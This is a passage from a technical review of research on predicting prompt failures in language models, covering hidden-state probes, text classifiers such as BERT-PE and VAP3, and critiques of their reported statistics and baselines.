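and the size of this difference is at most ‖g‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖, the length of the gradient times the distance between the hidden states.

The distance therefore limits how much the log-probability can change. The actual change also depends on the angle between g and the step from h₀ to h₁. If the gradient has length 0.05 and the distance is 70, the limit is 3.5. At that distance, a cosine of 0.2 raises the log-probability by 0.7 and makes the correct option about twice as likely, while a cosine of −0.2 makes it about half as likely. Finding the sign requires the gradient for the correct answer, and a user who knew that answer wouldn't need the prediction. Liu and Chu also found that the limit follows a similar trend over the layers whether the token is the correct option or an incorrect one, so a high limit is not a sign of a worse answer.

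Liu and Chu measured these quantities in eleven small models, the largest with 4 billion parameters, using 12 templates and 500 questions from each of several datasets. In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance between equivalent prompts grew from near zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank, but the product of distance and gradient still rose. They conclude that language models push equivalent prompts apart, whereas an image classifier clusters pictures of the same kind of object.

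That conclusion goes further than the measurements support. For the image classifier, Liu and Chu scaled every vector to length 1 before measuring distances. Vectors of length 1 can't be 70 apart, so the language model vectors can't have been scaled this way. If hidden states get longer in later layers, the distance between any two prompts will grow, whether or not they mean the same thing. The templates also differ in more than wording. Some end with "Answer:" and others with the last option, so the last token isn't the same word. The linear approximation holds only for small steps, and 70 may not be small. Liu and Chu acknowledge that the approximation may introduce errors.

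*Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026) reports a different result. It fits a transformation from a model's hidden states under one prompt to its hidden states under a reworded second prompt, then tests on new inputs whether the transformed states match those under the second prompt's standard wording. The match was good at most layers in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but mainly in the deeper layers in LLaVA, a model that also accepts images. Equivalent wordings can have hidden states some distance apart and still shift the model in much the same way, which is another reason not to treat distance as a sign of trouble.

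The distance a hidden state moves seems useful for comparing kinds of damage to a prompt. Liu and Chu found that typos usually moved it farthest, followed by stray spaces and punctuation, then by swapping one to three words for synonyms. Romanou and colleagues found a similar order when measuring accuracy, and typos hurt Claude Opus 4.5 much more than paraphrases did. But typos can be spotted without reading hidden states.

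Another experiment, by Liu and Chu, helps show how much a single vector can tell us. They ran a model on one wording, replaced its hidden state at a chosen layer with the state from an equivalent wording, and let the model continue. For Qwen1.5-4B on ARC-Challenge, the average gap in the log-probability of the correct option was 2.49 without the replacement, which means one wording made that option about twelve times as likely as the other. Replacing the state a quarter of the way through the layers reduced the gap to 1.66. The gap was 1.06 when the state was replaced at the halfway point and 0.73 at three quarters.

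They present this as confirmation that distance causes sensitivity, but the confirmation is weak, because copying a state from one run into another brings the outputs closer whether or not the theory is right. The remaining gap is more informative. Replacing the states of every token would have made the two runs identical from that layer on, so this gap must come from the other tokens of the prompt, which later layers still use. At the halfway point, where Fu and Barez measured their distances, those tokens account for more than 40% of the original gap. This result covers only the first token of the answer. In a long reply, the model can use the whole prompt again for each new token, so the last token's vector probably holds an even smaller share of the information that affects the output.

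### The same internal value, different answers

*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, 2026) traces a counting failure inside small models. When asked how many times "apple" appears in a list of ten apples separated by spaces, Llama-3.2-3B answers 14. Yet linear probes trained on lists of different lengths could read the correct count from the hidden states at every layer after the first embedding step, with an R² of at least 0.93 (1 would be a perfect prediction). The model represents the count well internally, but a component in layer 26 of 28 overwrites it.

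Venkatesh then tried five wordings of the question and interpreted each hidden state with the logit lens, applying the model's final output step to it early and noting the most likely digit.

| Wording | Digit entering layer 26 | Digit leaving layer 26 | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 14 | 14 |
| "How many" | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| List first | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| "Tally" | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| Simple | 8 | 8 | 8 |

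The original and "how many" wordings both have the right digit entering layer 26, but only "how many" gives the right answer. "Tally" still has the wrong digit after layer 26 but ends up with the right answer. Predicting success whenever the digit entering layer 26 was right would have been correct for three of the five wordings.

The two wordings share a digit, but their full vectors differ. The digit is only the most likely output decoded from thousands of numbers, and Venkatesh argues that the difference that triggers the error arises before layer 26. A probe trained on many wordings of counting questions might well detect it. The experiment covers five wordings of one task, so it can't show how common such failures are. It does show that a probe that checks whether the model has the right information can miss the difference between a good wording and a bad one.

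The trigger in this case is also very specific. Separating the apples with commas was enough to make Llama-3.2-3B count correctly, and in the smaller Llama-3.2-1B the error appeared with repeated words but not with repeated digits. If bad wordings of other requests fail for equally specific reasons, no single direction in the hidden states will mark them all. That would explain why Cao and colleagues found chance-level accuracy on new requests, even if the scores were perfectly reliable. It is a weaker explanation for the same result on new wordings of familiar requests, because the probe had already seen eight wordings of each. The small sample and the noise are more likely explanations there.

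## Hidden states as a guide to which questions will fail

Probes are much better at predicting which questions a model will get wrong than at ranking different wordings of the same request. Several studies from 2026 report AUROCs near 0.9 for probes that use hidden states computed before the model writes anything. But these studies tested each question in one wording, so their scores may reflect only how hard the questions are.

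### Predicting whether code will pass its tests

*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) tested Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open model, on 444 programming tasks from LiveCodeBench, which grades code by running it against unit tests. The model wrote one solution per task, and 178 (40.1%) passed.

Before the model wrote any code, Di Cicco saved the hidden state of the last prompt token at each of the top eight layers. Each state has 2,560 numbers. Building the probe took three steps:

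1. Rescale each number so that it has a mean of zero and a variance of one over the training tasks.
2. Apply principal component analysis and keep enough directions to cover 95% of the variance.
3. Fit a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the remaining numbers into a probability of passing.

Di Cicco trained the probe on 80% of the tasks, scored it on the rest, and repeated this for 50 random splits, using only the training tasks to choose the layer. The average AUROC was 0.881.

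Prompt length in tokens was enough on its own to reach an AUROC of 0.657. To check whether the probe was mostly measuring length, Di Cicco removed the linear effect of length from each of the probe's 2,560 inputs. A regression fitted on the training tasks predicts each input from the prompt's length, and the probe receives the actual value minus the predicted one. If the regression predicts 1.3 for a 400-token prompt and the actual value is 1.5, the probe receives 0.2. With the linear effect of length removed, the probe's AUROC was still 0.842.

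The reported interval of ±0.008 covers only the variation between splits of the same 444 tasks. The standard error from the choice of tasks is closer to 0.02, which is still small compared with the probe's lead over length.

Length is a weak stand-in for difficulty, though. The tasks came from LiveCodeBench's easy, medium and hard tiers, but Di Cicco didn't compare the probe with those labels. The model also had to finish within 1,024 tokens, so a probe could do better by recognising tasks that need long programs.

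*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger baseline on the same benchmark, a classifier that uses only the words in a task and gives more weight to rare ones. Both the probe and the word classifier predicted whether at least one of five solutions would pass. For Qwen2.5-Coder-3B the probe scored 0.91 and the word classifier 0.86, and for the 7B version they scored 0.90 and 0.84. The word classifier therefore achieved more than four fifths of the probe's lead over chance. Hidden states added more in mathematics, where the probe scored 0.84 and the word classifier 0.64 for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B.

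Lugoloobi and colleagues also used about 4,000 competition problems with difficulty ratings based on secondary-school students' results. Probes on the hidden states of five model configurations predicted those ratings with Spearman correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, but the probes' correlations with the model's own success rate were only 0.40 to 0.64. So the hidden states were a better guide to which problems students find hard than to which ones the model would get wrong.

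Longer reasoning made failures harder to predict. When GPT-OSS-20B moved from low to high reasoning effort on mathematics, its accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A nonlinear probe reached 0.76 at high effort, so the hidden states still contained some of the signal that the linear probe missed. A model that reasons at length has more opportunity after the last prompt token to correct a poor start or spoil a good one.

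Di Cicco used one wording and one graded solution per task, so the score of 0.881 may reflect task difficulty alone. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026), a predictor based only on task difficulty reached a pooled AUROC of 0.945 on AI agent runs.

Some tasks in Di Cicco's data had several prompts. After a failed solution, the model received a new prompt containing its code and the error message, for up to five attempts in all. These prompts differ in content as well as wording, and only 20 of the 266 failed tasks were later solved, so the data can't show whether the probe would detect a bad wording.

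### IntroLM

The probes above use a hidden state that the model computes in order to choose its next token. Hosseini Kasnavieh, Haffari and colleagues (2026), in *IntroLM*, argue that this state is poorly suited to judging how hard a prompt is, and train the model to compute a separate one. Their method works as follows:

1. Add a special token to the end of the prompt.
2. Run the model over the prompt, so that the special token gets a hidden state that draws on all the tokens before it.
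3. Use a small classifier to turn that hidden state into a probability that the answer will be good.
4. Discard the special token and generate the answer from the original prompt.

Training changes only the classifier, the special token's starting vector and a low-rank adapter, which is a pair of narrow matrices whose product is added to a weight matrix of the model. If h is a token's vector, W a weight matrix, and B and A the two narrow matrices, the model computes

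hW + m × hBA

where m is 1 for the special token and 0 for all others. The original prompt tokens therefore pass through an unchanged model, and the answer is the same as it would have been without the method.

Hosseini Kasnavieh and colleagues applied this to Qwen3-8B on three sets of prompts. The general set has 136,515 questions from MMLU and MMLU-Pro, which test knowledge across many subjects, and from GSM8K. HotpotQA has 97,074 questions that require combining facts from several passages. The chat set is a sample of real user prompts. Other language models graded the answers, and about 21% of the general questions, 14% of the HotpotQA questions and half of the chat prompts counted as failures.

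The main baseline was DeBERTa-v3-large, a text classifier with 435 million parameters, trained on the same labels. The comparison also included a small scorer that uses a fixed numerical summary of the prompt, and an ordinary probe on the last prompt token. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Prompts | IntroLM | Ordinary probe | DeBERTa-v3-large | Small scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0.891 | 0.871 | 0.758 | 0.692 |
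| HotpotQA | 0.863 | 0.810 | 0.718 | 0.521 |
| Chat | 0.901 | – | 0.863 | 0.761 |

The ordinary probe accounts for most of IntroLM's lead over DeBERTa on the general questions. On HotpotQA the comparison is uneven, because the prompts average about 1,500 tokens and DeBERTa reads at most 512. Training IntroLM on only the first 512 tokens lowered its score to 0.778 and removed more than half of its lead.

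IntroLM has the same weakness as the code probe, since each question has one wording and one label. The general set also mixes three tests that probably differ in difficulty. If half the questions came from a test with a 10% failure rate and half from one with a 40% failure rate, a predictor that only recognised the source of each question would reach an AUROC of 0.70.

Hosseini Kasnavieh and colleagues only need to predict which questions are hard, because they send a prompt to the larger Qwen3-32B when Qwen3-8B seems likely to fail. This took up to 50% fewer calls to the larger model than routing with a DeBERTa classifier at the same reliability. A user who wants to know whether to rephrase needs more than a prediction that the question is hard.

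### Predicting one model from another

If a probe detects something peculiar to the model that will answer, another model's hidden states should be a poor substitute. Hosseini Kasnavieh and colleagues tested this by using IntroLM to predict Qwen3-1.7B's success on the general questions. The AUROC was 0.842 with Qwen3-1.7B's own hidden states and 0.838 with those of the larger Qwen3-8B.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, ran a fuller version of the test with Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on three factual and two mathematical datasets. Probes on another model's hidden states did as well as probes on the answering model's own states in mathematics for all three models, and on factual questions for two of the three. The models were right or wrong together on roughly 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones, so when one model is likely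 to fail a question, the others usually are too.

Ashuach and colleagues removed this overlap by scoring the probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. A model's own hidden states then had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none in mathematics. All the probes did much worse on this subset than on the full test.

Most of the signal therefore seems to come from the question, and a small part from what a particular model remembers. Even that small part may be the same for every wording, since a model that never learned a fact can't recall it however the question is phrased. Cao and colleagues concluded that each model has its own bad wordings, and to the extent that this is true, a signal shared between models will miss them.

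### Wrong answers and refusals

When a small model lacks a fact, it may refuse to answer or confabulate (give a confident wrong answer). Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, used probes on the last prompt token to predict which would happen. The test, ConfabQA, has 784 questions about well-known facts, obscure facts, and events after the model's training data ends. It includes obscure facts because, without them, the questions the model answered correctly would be almost the same as those about facts old enough to be in its training data.

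Qwen3-1.7B answered 235 questions correctly, refused 147 and got 402 wrong. Kazei compared each probe's accuracy with the best of four baselines that use only the question's text and labels such as its subject. The probe was better than the best baseline at separating refusals from confabulations, by 7.4 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B, 16.3 for Gemma 2 2B and 2.2 for Llama 3.2 3B, though the Llama margin is within the variation between test splits.

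Correct answers were harder to predict. For Qwen3-1.7B, the probe's margin was 2.4 points over all questions and −2.5 points among the obscure ones. Small positive margins mean little here because Kazei reports the best of 29 layers, which raises the score slightly even when there is no signal. On PopQA, another set of factual questions, Llama 3.2 3B had a margin of 24.9 points, against 4.4 for Qwen3-1.7B. Qwen3-4B is larger than the Llama model but had a margin of only 5.8, so size doesn't explain the gap. Kazei points to Llama's later training, in which its developers taught it to refuse questions it had answered confidently but wrongly.

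Kazei argues that refusals are easier to predict than correctness because whether a model refuses depends on the model itself, whereas whether its answer is correct depends on the world. Nearly all of Qwen3-1.7B's refusals opened with a phrase like "As of my knowledge cutoff", and the probe's direction corresponded to the word "as". When Kazei pushed the hidden state along that direction on 30 questions that the model had got wrong, up to 100% of the answers opened like refusals but only 30% were refusals, so the probe had mostly detected the answer's first word. Similarly, Lee and colleagues found in their work on code structures that the form of an answer was easier to predict than its quality.

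Kazei ran each question once, without random sampling, so the correctness margins again come from comparing different questions. The baselines control for some signs of difficulty, but a probe could beat them by recognising finer differences in how obscure the facts are, and that would not be evidence about the effects of wording.

### Testing a probe across wordings

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested how well a pre-execution probe distinguishes between paraphrases of the same question. Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) come closest in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*. They gave two Gemma 3 models multiple-choice questions from eight datasets, using three prompt formats and four orders of the answer options, and looked for sparse-autoencoder features that predict wrong answers.

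Some features predicted errors, but many also varied with the format, the letter of the correct option or the topic. The researchers screened the features chosen by another method, HalluSAE, and 95.5% failed. The screen is strict. A feature fails if it ranks in the top fifth on any of four tests for these influences, so about 59% would fail if the tests were unrelated. When the researchers raised or lowered a feature that had passed, its effect on the correct option was inconsistent across formats and answer orders. They trained their probes on all versions of all questions together, so the probes' scores mix difficulty with format. The wording of each question stayed the same across versions.

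The code probe would be a good place to run the missing experiment, because unit tests grade answers without the noise of a judge model:

1. Write ten wordings of each of the 444 tasks and check that each one keeps every requirement.
2. Generate four solutions per wording, 17,760 in all, and record how often each wording succeeds.
3. Train the probe on some tasks and test it on others, keeping all the wordings of a task on the same side of the split.
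4. Compute the AUROC using only pairs of wordings of the same task.

A score reliably above 0.5 would mean that the probe detects something about wording as well as difficulty. If 100 test tasks each had five good and five bad wordings, the standard error of the average score would be about 0.02 for a probe that guessed at random, so even 0.55 would be reasonable evidence of a signal. Researchers would have to repeat the length check within tasks, because rewordings differ in length too.

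It would take less work to start by running the existing probe on the new wordings without retraining it. If its output hardly changes between wordings of one task, it can't rank them. Even if the output changes, the changes may be unrelated to which wordings succeed.

### A probe direction that failed on reworded questions

*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) gives a reason to expect trouble. Zolfaghari trained two versions of each of five models, one on correct answers to TruthfulQA questions and the other on plausible but wrong answers. A linear probe distinguished the hidden states of the two versions with an AUROC of at least 0.9997 for every model on the original questions, and at least 0.99 for four of the five on MMLU questions.

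Zolfaghari then reworded 106 held-out TruthfulQA questions by substituting synonyms, restructuring the sentences, or translating them into another language and back. With the direction from the original questions, the AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 for all five models and all three kinds of rewording. Zolfaghari concludes that the direction depends heavily on surface phrasing.

The probe's task was to identify a version of the model that had learned to answer falsely, whatever the prompt, so the experiment doesn't test prompt quality. Rewording may not have caused the whole drop in the probe's performance. Fine-tuning leaves a trace of its own, and a probe could distinguish two versions trained on unrelated data with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. Zolfaghari also lost the original computing environment, so the adapters in the rewording test may have had different settings from those in the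 main experiment. If the probe's direction came from one set of adapters and the reworded questions went through another, the probe could have failed even with the original wording. That might explain why it still worked on a different exam but failed when a few words were replaced. Scoring the original held-out questions with the second set of adapters would show whether the adapters caused any of the drop.

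*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a much better result for a different kind of probe, trained on the hidden states of Qwen2-7B to separate correct from incorrect answers to TruthfulQA questions. The probe kept an AUROC of 0.926 on reworded answers to new questions. But the rewording only added a phrase such as "To be precise" before the same answer, and the wording of the questions stayed the same, so this is a much easier test than paraphrasing the question.

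Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, link this problem to perplexity. They altered true and false statements with typos, unusual word order and translation, then trained new probes on the altered statements to tell true from false. For Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC on a set of simple statements started at 0.96 or higher and fell as the average perplexity of the altered set rose. The pattern held across four model families.

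Haller and colleagues found that the distinction between true and false blurred even for questions that the model answered correctly in the standard test. A blurred distinction therefore doesn't necessarily mean a wrong answer, which limits its use for predicting bad prompts. Each of their data points is also an average over a whole altered dataset, so the trend doesn't show whether perplexity could rank two wordings of one statement.

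## Text classifiers and models' own judgments

Unlike methods based on perplexity or hidden states, a text classifier does not require access to a model's probabilities or internal values. It is a separate, usually much smaller model that learns from past results which prompts tend to fail, then judges new prompts by their text alone. Another option is to ask the answering model whether it can handle a prompt, or which of two wordings it would answer better.

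### PromptSET

*Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues, 2025) compared text classifiers with models' own judgments on a dataset called PromptSET. The dataset has 11,469 questions from HotpotQA and from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions with lists of accepted answers. Two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral-NeMo, reworded each question nine times, which makes 114,690 prompts including the originals. The same models then answered the prompts, and the researchers checked each answer against the accepted ones. They split the data by question, with 8,028 for training and 3,441 for testing, so no classifier trained on another wording of a test question.

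PromptSET has over a hundred times as many questions as RobustAlpacaEval, and marking a short factual answer is much less noisy than asking a judge model to rate an essay. But its rewordings are less reliable. Models wrote them, and Razavi and colleagues filtered them for similarity to the original but don't report having people check them. In one of their examples, "At which city do the Blue and White Niles meet?" became "At which geographical location do the Blue and White Niles meet", and Llama 3.1 answered "Sudan's confluence" instead of Khartoum. The new wording no longer asks for a city, so that answer is arguably fair. Another rewording turned a question about which member of the Monkees was born in Maryland but grew up in Washington into "Who is the Monkee with a connection to the nation's capital?" A classifier could learn to spot vague questions like these, which would be useful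 but easier than choosing between wordings with the same meaning.

### Predictors borrowed from search engines

Some of the predictors come from query performance prediction, a task in search-engine research that involves estimating how good a query's results will be when nobody has marked which documents are relevant. *VAP3* (2025), an anonymous follow-up to PromptSET, traces one of the field's main ideas, query clarity, to a 2002 paper by Cronen-Townsend, Zhou and Croft. Pre-retrieval methods examine only the query and perhaps statistics about the document collection, while post-retrieval methods also examine the results and usually predict better.

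A language model returns no list of documents and has no collection to search, so Razavi and colleagues could use only methods based on the query alone. Four of these measure specificity, on the assumption that a specific query is easier to satisfy than a general one. They place the query's words in an embedding space, where words with related meanings are close together, link each word to its neighbours, and measure how central it is in the resulting network. Each method produces a number, which Razavi and colleagues turned into a yes-or-no prediction by splitting the prompts at the average score.

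The fifth method, BERT-PE, learns from examples. BERT, a language model from 2018 that produces a vector for a text, reads the prompt, and a small network turns the vector h into a probability of success:

μ = σ( W₂ · φ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂ )

Here φ is a simple nonlinear function, σ maps the result to between 0 and 1, and training sets the weights W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ so that μ is high for prompts the model answered correctly. Razavi and colleagues also trained an ordinary BERT text classifier on the same labels, and asked Llama 3.1 and Mistral-NeMo whether they could answer each prompt.

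### Comparing the scores with a constant guess

The published accuracies mean little without the share of prompts that the model answered correctly, because a predictor can score well on a hard test by always predicting failure. Razavi and colleagues don't report that share, but one can work it out from their other figures. Let b be the share of prompts answered correctly, A a predictor's accuracy, R its recall (the share of successes that it predicted) and P its precision (the share of its predicted successes that were real). The predictor's errors are the successes it missed, b(1 − R), and the failures it called successes, bR(1/P − 1). Adding them and solving for b gives

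b = (1 − A) / (1 + R/P − 2R)

For Llama 3.1's predictions of its own answers on HotpotQA, A is 0.1696, R is 0.9419 and P is 0.1150, so b is 0.8304/7.307, or 11.4%. Seven of the eight predictors give values between 11.3% and 11.4%, which is good evidence that the calculation is right. On TriviaQA, b is about 45%. The table shows accuracy on Llama 3.1's answers, with a constant prediction of failure for comparison.

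| Predictor | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict failure (calculated) | about 55% | about 89% |
| Llama 3.1, asked if it can answer | 46.6% | 17.0% |
| Mistral-NeMo, asked the same | 50.5% | 37.4% |
| Four specificity methods | 48.1–50.6% | 53.3–56.5% |
| BERT text classifier | 66.0% | 52.6% |
| BERT-PE | 64.8% | 71.0% |

On HotpotQA, always predicting failure is far more accurate than every method. BERT-PE still correctly identified 59% of the successes and about 72% of the failures, and a prompt it marked as answerable had a 22% chance of a correct answer, compared with 11% for prompts overall. The average of these two rates is about 66% on HotpotQA and 65% on TriviaQA, where guessing would get 50%. So BERT-PE's skill was about the same on both datasets, and its accuracy differed because the model answered correctly more often on one than on the other.

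The specificity methods perform close to chance on both datasets. Razavi and colleagues suggest that rewordings of a question are too similar in specificity for these methods to tell apart. That can't be the whole explanation, because the test also compares different questions, which vary a great deal in specificity. Specificity probably matters less for answering questions than for searching. A vague query can make a search engine return too many loosely related pages, but a more precise question won't help a language model that never learned the answer.

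#### The BERT result on HotpotQA

The ordinary BERT classifier's figures for HotpotQA are inconsistent with the rest. Its recall of 0.017 and precision of 0.813 should give an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of about 0.03, but the published F1 is 0.360. Its figures also imply that the model answered 48% of the prompts correctly, not 11%.

Razavi and colleagues may have scored all four BERT classifiers on the same TriviaQA prompts by mistake, which would explain both oddities. The F1 comes out at exactly 0.360 if it is the average of two scores, one for successes and one for failures, and 48% of the prompts were answerable. The BERT classifier's other three results, for TriviaQA and for Mistral-NeMo's answers, also imply 48%, which is the share of TriviaQA prompts that Mistral-NeMo answered correctly, judging by the self-evaluation results. A classifier trained on HotpotQA,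 where almost nine answers in ten are wrong, would predict failure for nearly everything, which would explain the recall of 0.017. This is a guess, but the published figures can't come from the same HotpotQA test that was used for the other predictors. *VAP3* reprints the row unchanged and interprets it as a sign that the classifier lacks robustness across datasets.

#### VAP3

The method in *VAP3* builds on BERT-PE. It pairs a prompt with each of its nine rewordings, predicts success from each pair, and averages the nine predictions. It also trains on copies of the prompts whose embeddings are slightly changed to maximize its error, so that it learns to ignore trivial edits. Its reported accuracy is 69.3% on TriviaQA and 73.0% on HotpotQA, the highest among the methods compared.

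By the same formula, the new method's figures imply that the model answered 67% of the TriviaQA prompts and 23% of the HotpotQA prompts correctly, but the BERT-PE figures, which *VAP3* reprints from PromptSET, imply 45% and 11%. The two methods must have been tested on different prompts or labels, so the new method's lead over BERT-PE could be an artefact. The baselines that *VAP3* adds, such as query clarity and a random guess, are a fairer comparison on HotpotQA because their figures also imply 23%. None of them was right on more than 53.3% of the prompts. At the success rates implied by the new method's figures, always predicting success on TriviaQA would score 67%, and always predicting failure on HotpotQA would score 77%, four points more than the new method.

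Averaging over rewordings is also poorly suited to choosing a wording, because the prediction for each wording depends on all the others, which will tend to make the ten predictions for a question similar. Writing nine rewordings of a trivia question also probably takes more computation than answering it in a few words, so it would often be more efficient to run the prompt.

### Does the classifier detect wording or difficulty?

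Neither study reports a within-question score, so we can't tell whether these classifiers could choose between wordings of the same question. A classifier could produce results like BERT-PE's just by recognising which questions are easy and which are hard. Razavi and colleagues found that when a model answered the original question correctly, it usually answered many of the rewordings correctly too. When it got the original wrong, typically only one of the ten wordings succeeded. *DOVE* (Habba, Arviv and colleagues, 2025), a collection of more than 250 million altered prompts and model outputs, also shows that some test questions are hard under every alteration.

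One PromptSET result does look like evidence about wording. Rewordings closer to the original, as measured by a small embedding model, were more likely to get correct answers. Razavi and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was trained on the original questions and handles unfamiliar wording less well. But a rewording further from the original is also more likely to have changed the question, as "geographical location" did. Questions with many details may also have closer rewordings than short ones, which would link closeness to correct answers across questions even if distance didn't matter within any single question.

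They also found that when both models failed a test question in its original wording, one or both often answered some rewording correctly. They see this as a reason to rephrase failed questions automatically. But some successes would be expected by chance, since each question got nine more attempts, and some rewordings may make the question easier.

PromptSET is large enough to make it easy to check whether BERT-PE can tell successful wordings of a question from failed ones. One could take the test questions that a model answered correctly under some wordings and incorrectly under others, and measure how often BERT-PE ranks a successful wording above a failed one. Even with 1,000 such questions, random guessing would score within about 0.02 of 0.5, so a small real effect would show up. The dataset is public, and the check requires no new answers from the language models.

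### Why a single ranking for all models is limited

A classifier that reads only the prompt and labels it the same way for every model can do well only to the extent that the same wordings work badly across models. For the seven models that Cao and colleagues tested, Kendall's W was 0.238, which corresponds to an average rank correlation of only about 0.11 between pairs of models.

This implies a limit on how well the classifier could do. Suppose each model's ranking of the wordings combines a ranking common to all models with a part of its own. If two models' rankings correlate at r, each correlates at √r with the common ranking. A classifier that had learned the common ranking perfectly would therefore correlate at about √0.11 = 0.33 with any one model's scores. Assuming normally distributed scores, as before, it would pick the better of two wordings about 61% of the time.

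Cao and colleagues also report W for smaller groups of models, and the same calculation applies.

| Models | Kendall's W | W expected by chance | Correlation between two models | Highest pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three sizes of Llama 2 | 0.443 | 0.333 | 0.16 | 63% |
| Two sizes of Gemma | 0.548 | 0.500 | 0.10 | 60% |
| Llama, Gemma and Mistral at 7b | 0.401 | 0.333 | 0.10 | 60% |
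| All seven | 0.238 | 0.143 | 0.11 | 61% |

Cao and colleagues describe agreement as moderate within a family of models and weak across all seven. Most of that difference comes from the number of models in each group. After correcting for chance, the two Gemma models agree no more than unrelated models do, and the Llama models agree only slightly more.

Cao and colleagues also counted how often models share a worst prompt. All three Llama models shared one for 2% of the requests, and both Gemma models for 13%. If each model's worst prompt were picked at random from the eleven, the figures would be about 0.8% and 9%, so with 100 requests the agreement is hard to distinguish from chance. The figure for all seven models was nearly zero, but that would be expected even with moderate agreement between them.

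The models also differed in which requests were sensitive to wording. Cao and colleagues called a request sensitive if a model's best and worst scores on it differed by more than a set threshold, such as 0.5. For each pair of models, they divided the number of requests that were sensitive for both by the number that were sensitive for at least one. The average over all pairs was below 0.2. The ratio expected by chance depends on how many requests are sensitive. If 30% were sensitive for each model and the two sets were unrelated, it would be about 0.18.

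Some of this disagreement must be noise in the scores. If the scores have a reliability of 0.25, a measured correlation of 0.11 between two models corresponds to a true correlation of about 0.44, and the models share many more weak spots than the measured correlation suggests. The limit for matching single measured scores would still be 61%, but such a classifier would be more useful in practice than its accuracy suggested.

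The limit also doesn't apply to a classifier trained separately for each model. Apart from random sampling, the prompt's text determines what a given model will answer, so in principle a classifier could make its prediction from the text alone. But it would have to learn the model's peculiarities from examples, and it would need new ones whenever the model changed. Razavi and colleagues trained separate classifiers for Llama 3.1 and Mistral-NeMo. BERT-PE scored 64.8% and 65.9% on TriviaQA and 71.0% for both models on HotpotQA. One would expect such similar scores if it had mostly learned which questions are hard for both models.

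### An evaluator that scores a prompt for each question

*Knowing How to Edit* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher accuracy, 83.7%. Its evaluator reads a question together with a prompt that says how to approach it, and predicts whether the model will usually answer correctly.

The training data are better than PromptSET's in one respect, because Chen and colleagues ran each prompt ten times on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and counted it as good if more than half of the answers were correct. The questions came from tests of reasoning, science and law. The 11,530 prompts came from three sources:

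- five standard templates, including direct questions, step-by-step reasoning and debates among several imagined experts;
- prompts that a model wrote for each question in six styles, such as Socratic questioning;
- mixtures that a model made by combining halves of two existing prompts.

These prompts differ in strategy as well as wording. For example, some ask for a debate between experts and others for a direct answer, so even a perfect evaluator for this data might not help with paraphrases.

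Chen and colleagues considered eight measures of prompt quality and kept the four that best predicted success. They are the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer, the consistency of its answers over repeated runs, the mutual information between prompt and answer, and the query entropy, which is

H = −Σ P(a) ln P(a)

where P(a) is how often the model gives answer a when it receives the question without a prompt. If its answers are split equally between two options, H is 0.69, and if it always gives the same answer, H is 0. Three measures that rely on a language model's opinion of the prompt (its clarity, coherence and specificity) were among the four weakest and were dropped.

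All four remaining measures require running the model, and one also requires the correct answer. To avoid this at prediction time, Chen and colleagues trained a version of Llama 8B to estimate the four measures from the text and to predict success from those estimates and the text itself. Once trained, the evaluator needs no trial answers, so it can make its prediction before the prompt is run.

#### Question difficulty in the 83.7%

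Query entropy had the largest weight in the trained evaluator, at 32.7%. By definition it doesn't depend on the prompt, so it can't help choose among prompts for the same question. Chen and colleagues conclude that question difficulty and model ability largely limit what a prompt can do. The large weight on query entropy also means that part of the 83.7% comes from recognising hard questions.

The way they split the data could make this worse. They trained on 80% of the samples and validated on the other 20%, and don't mention keeping all the prompts for a question on the same side. They drew at most 100 training questions from each dataset, so each question probably had sixteen or more prompts. If they split the samples at random, the evaluator would have trained on about thirteen other prompts for nearly every validation question. It could then score well by memorizing which questions'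 prompts usually succeed. If 84% of the prompts for a typical question had the same outcome, predicting each question's usual outcome would give about 84% accuracy without using the prompts at all.

Some of the comparisons with simpler methods are consistent with this explanation. A classifier that received the true values of the measures and a numerical summary of the text was right only 69% of the time. The evaluator had to estimate the measures and still did far better, so it must have found something else in the text. When Chen and colleagues removed the evaluator's representation of the text and left it only its estimates, its accuracy fell to 67.3%. The evaluator could have identified the question from the text, but a fine-tuned language model may also just be better at judging prompts than a small classifier. Chen and colleagues don't report the share of good prompts, so it isn't clear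 how much better any of these results is than always giving the same answer.

#### Using the evaluator to improve prompts

Chen and colleagues also used the evaluator to decide when to rewrite a prompt and which of the four measures to address. If the evaluator attributes a predicted failure to inconsistent answers, for example, the system might add a fixed answer format. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions not used in training, accuracy rose from 47% to 52% for Llama 3, from 46% to 51% for Llama 3.1 and from 51% to 57% for GPT-4o. Accuracy on the legal test rose from 55% to 70% for Llama 3, and the gains on GPQA were one or two points.

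The MedQA results show that the whole system can improve answers to new questions, though with 100 test questions each accuracy has a standard error of about 5 points. They are weaker evidence about the evaluator's forecasts, because a model rewrites the prompt and adds instructions, which might help even if the evaluator chose prompts at random. To isolate the evaluator's contribution, Chen and colleagues would need to compare the system with one that rewrites every prompt or a random selection. They could also have reported the evaluator's accuracy on MedQA, where it could not have remembered the questions from training.

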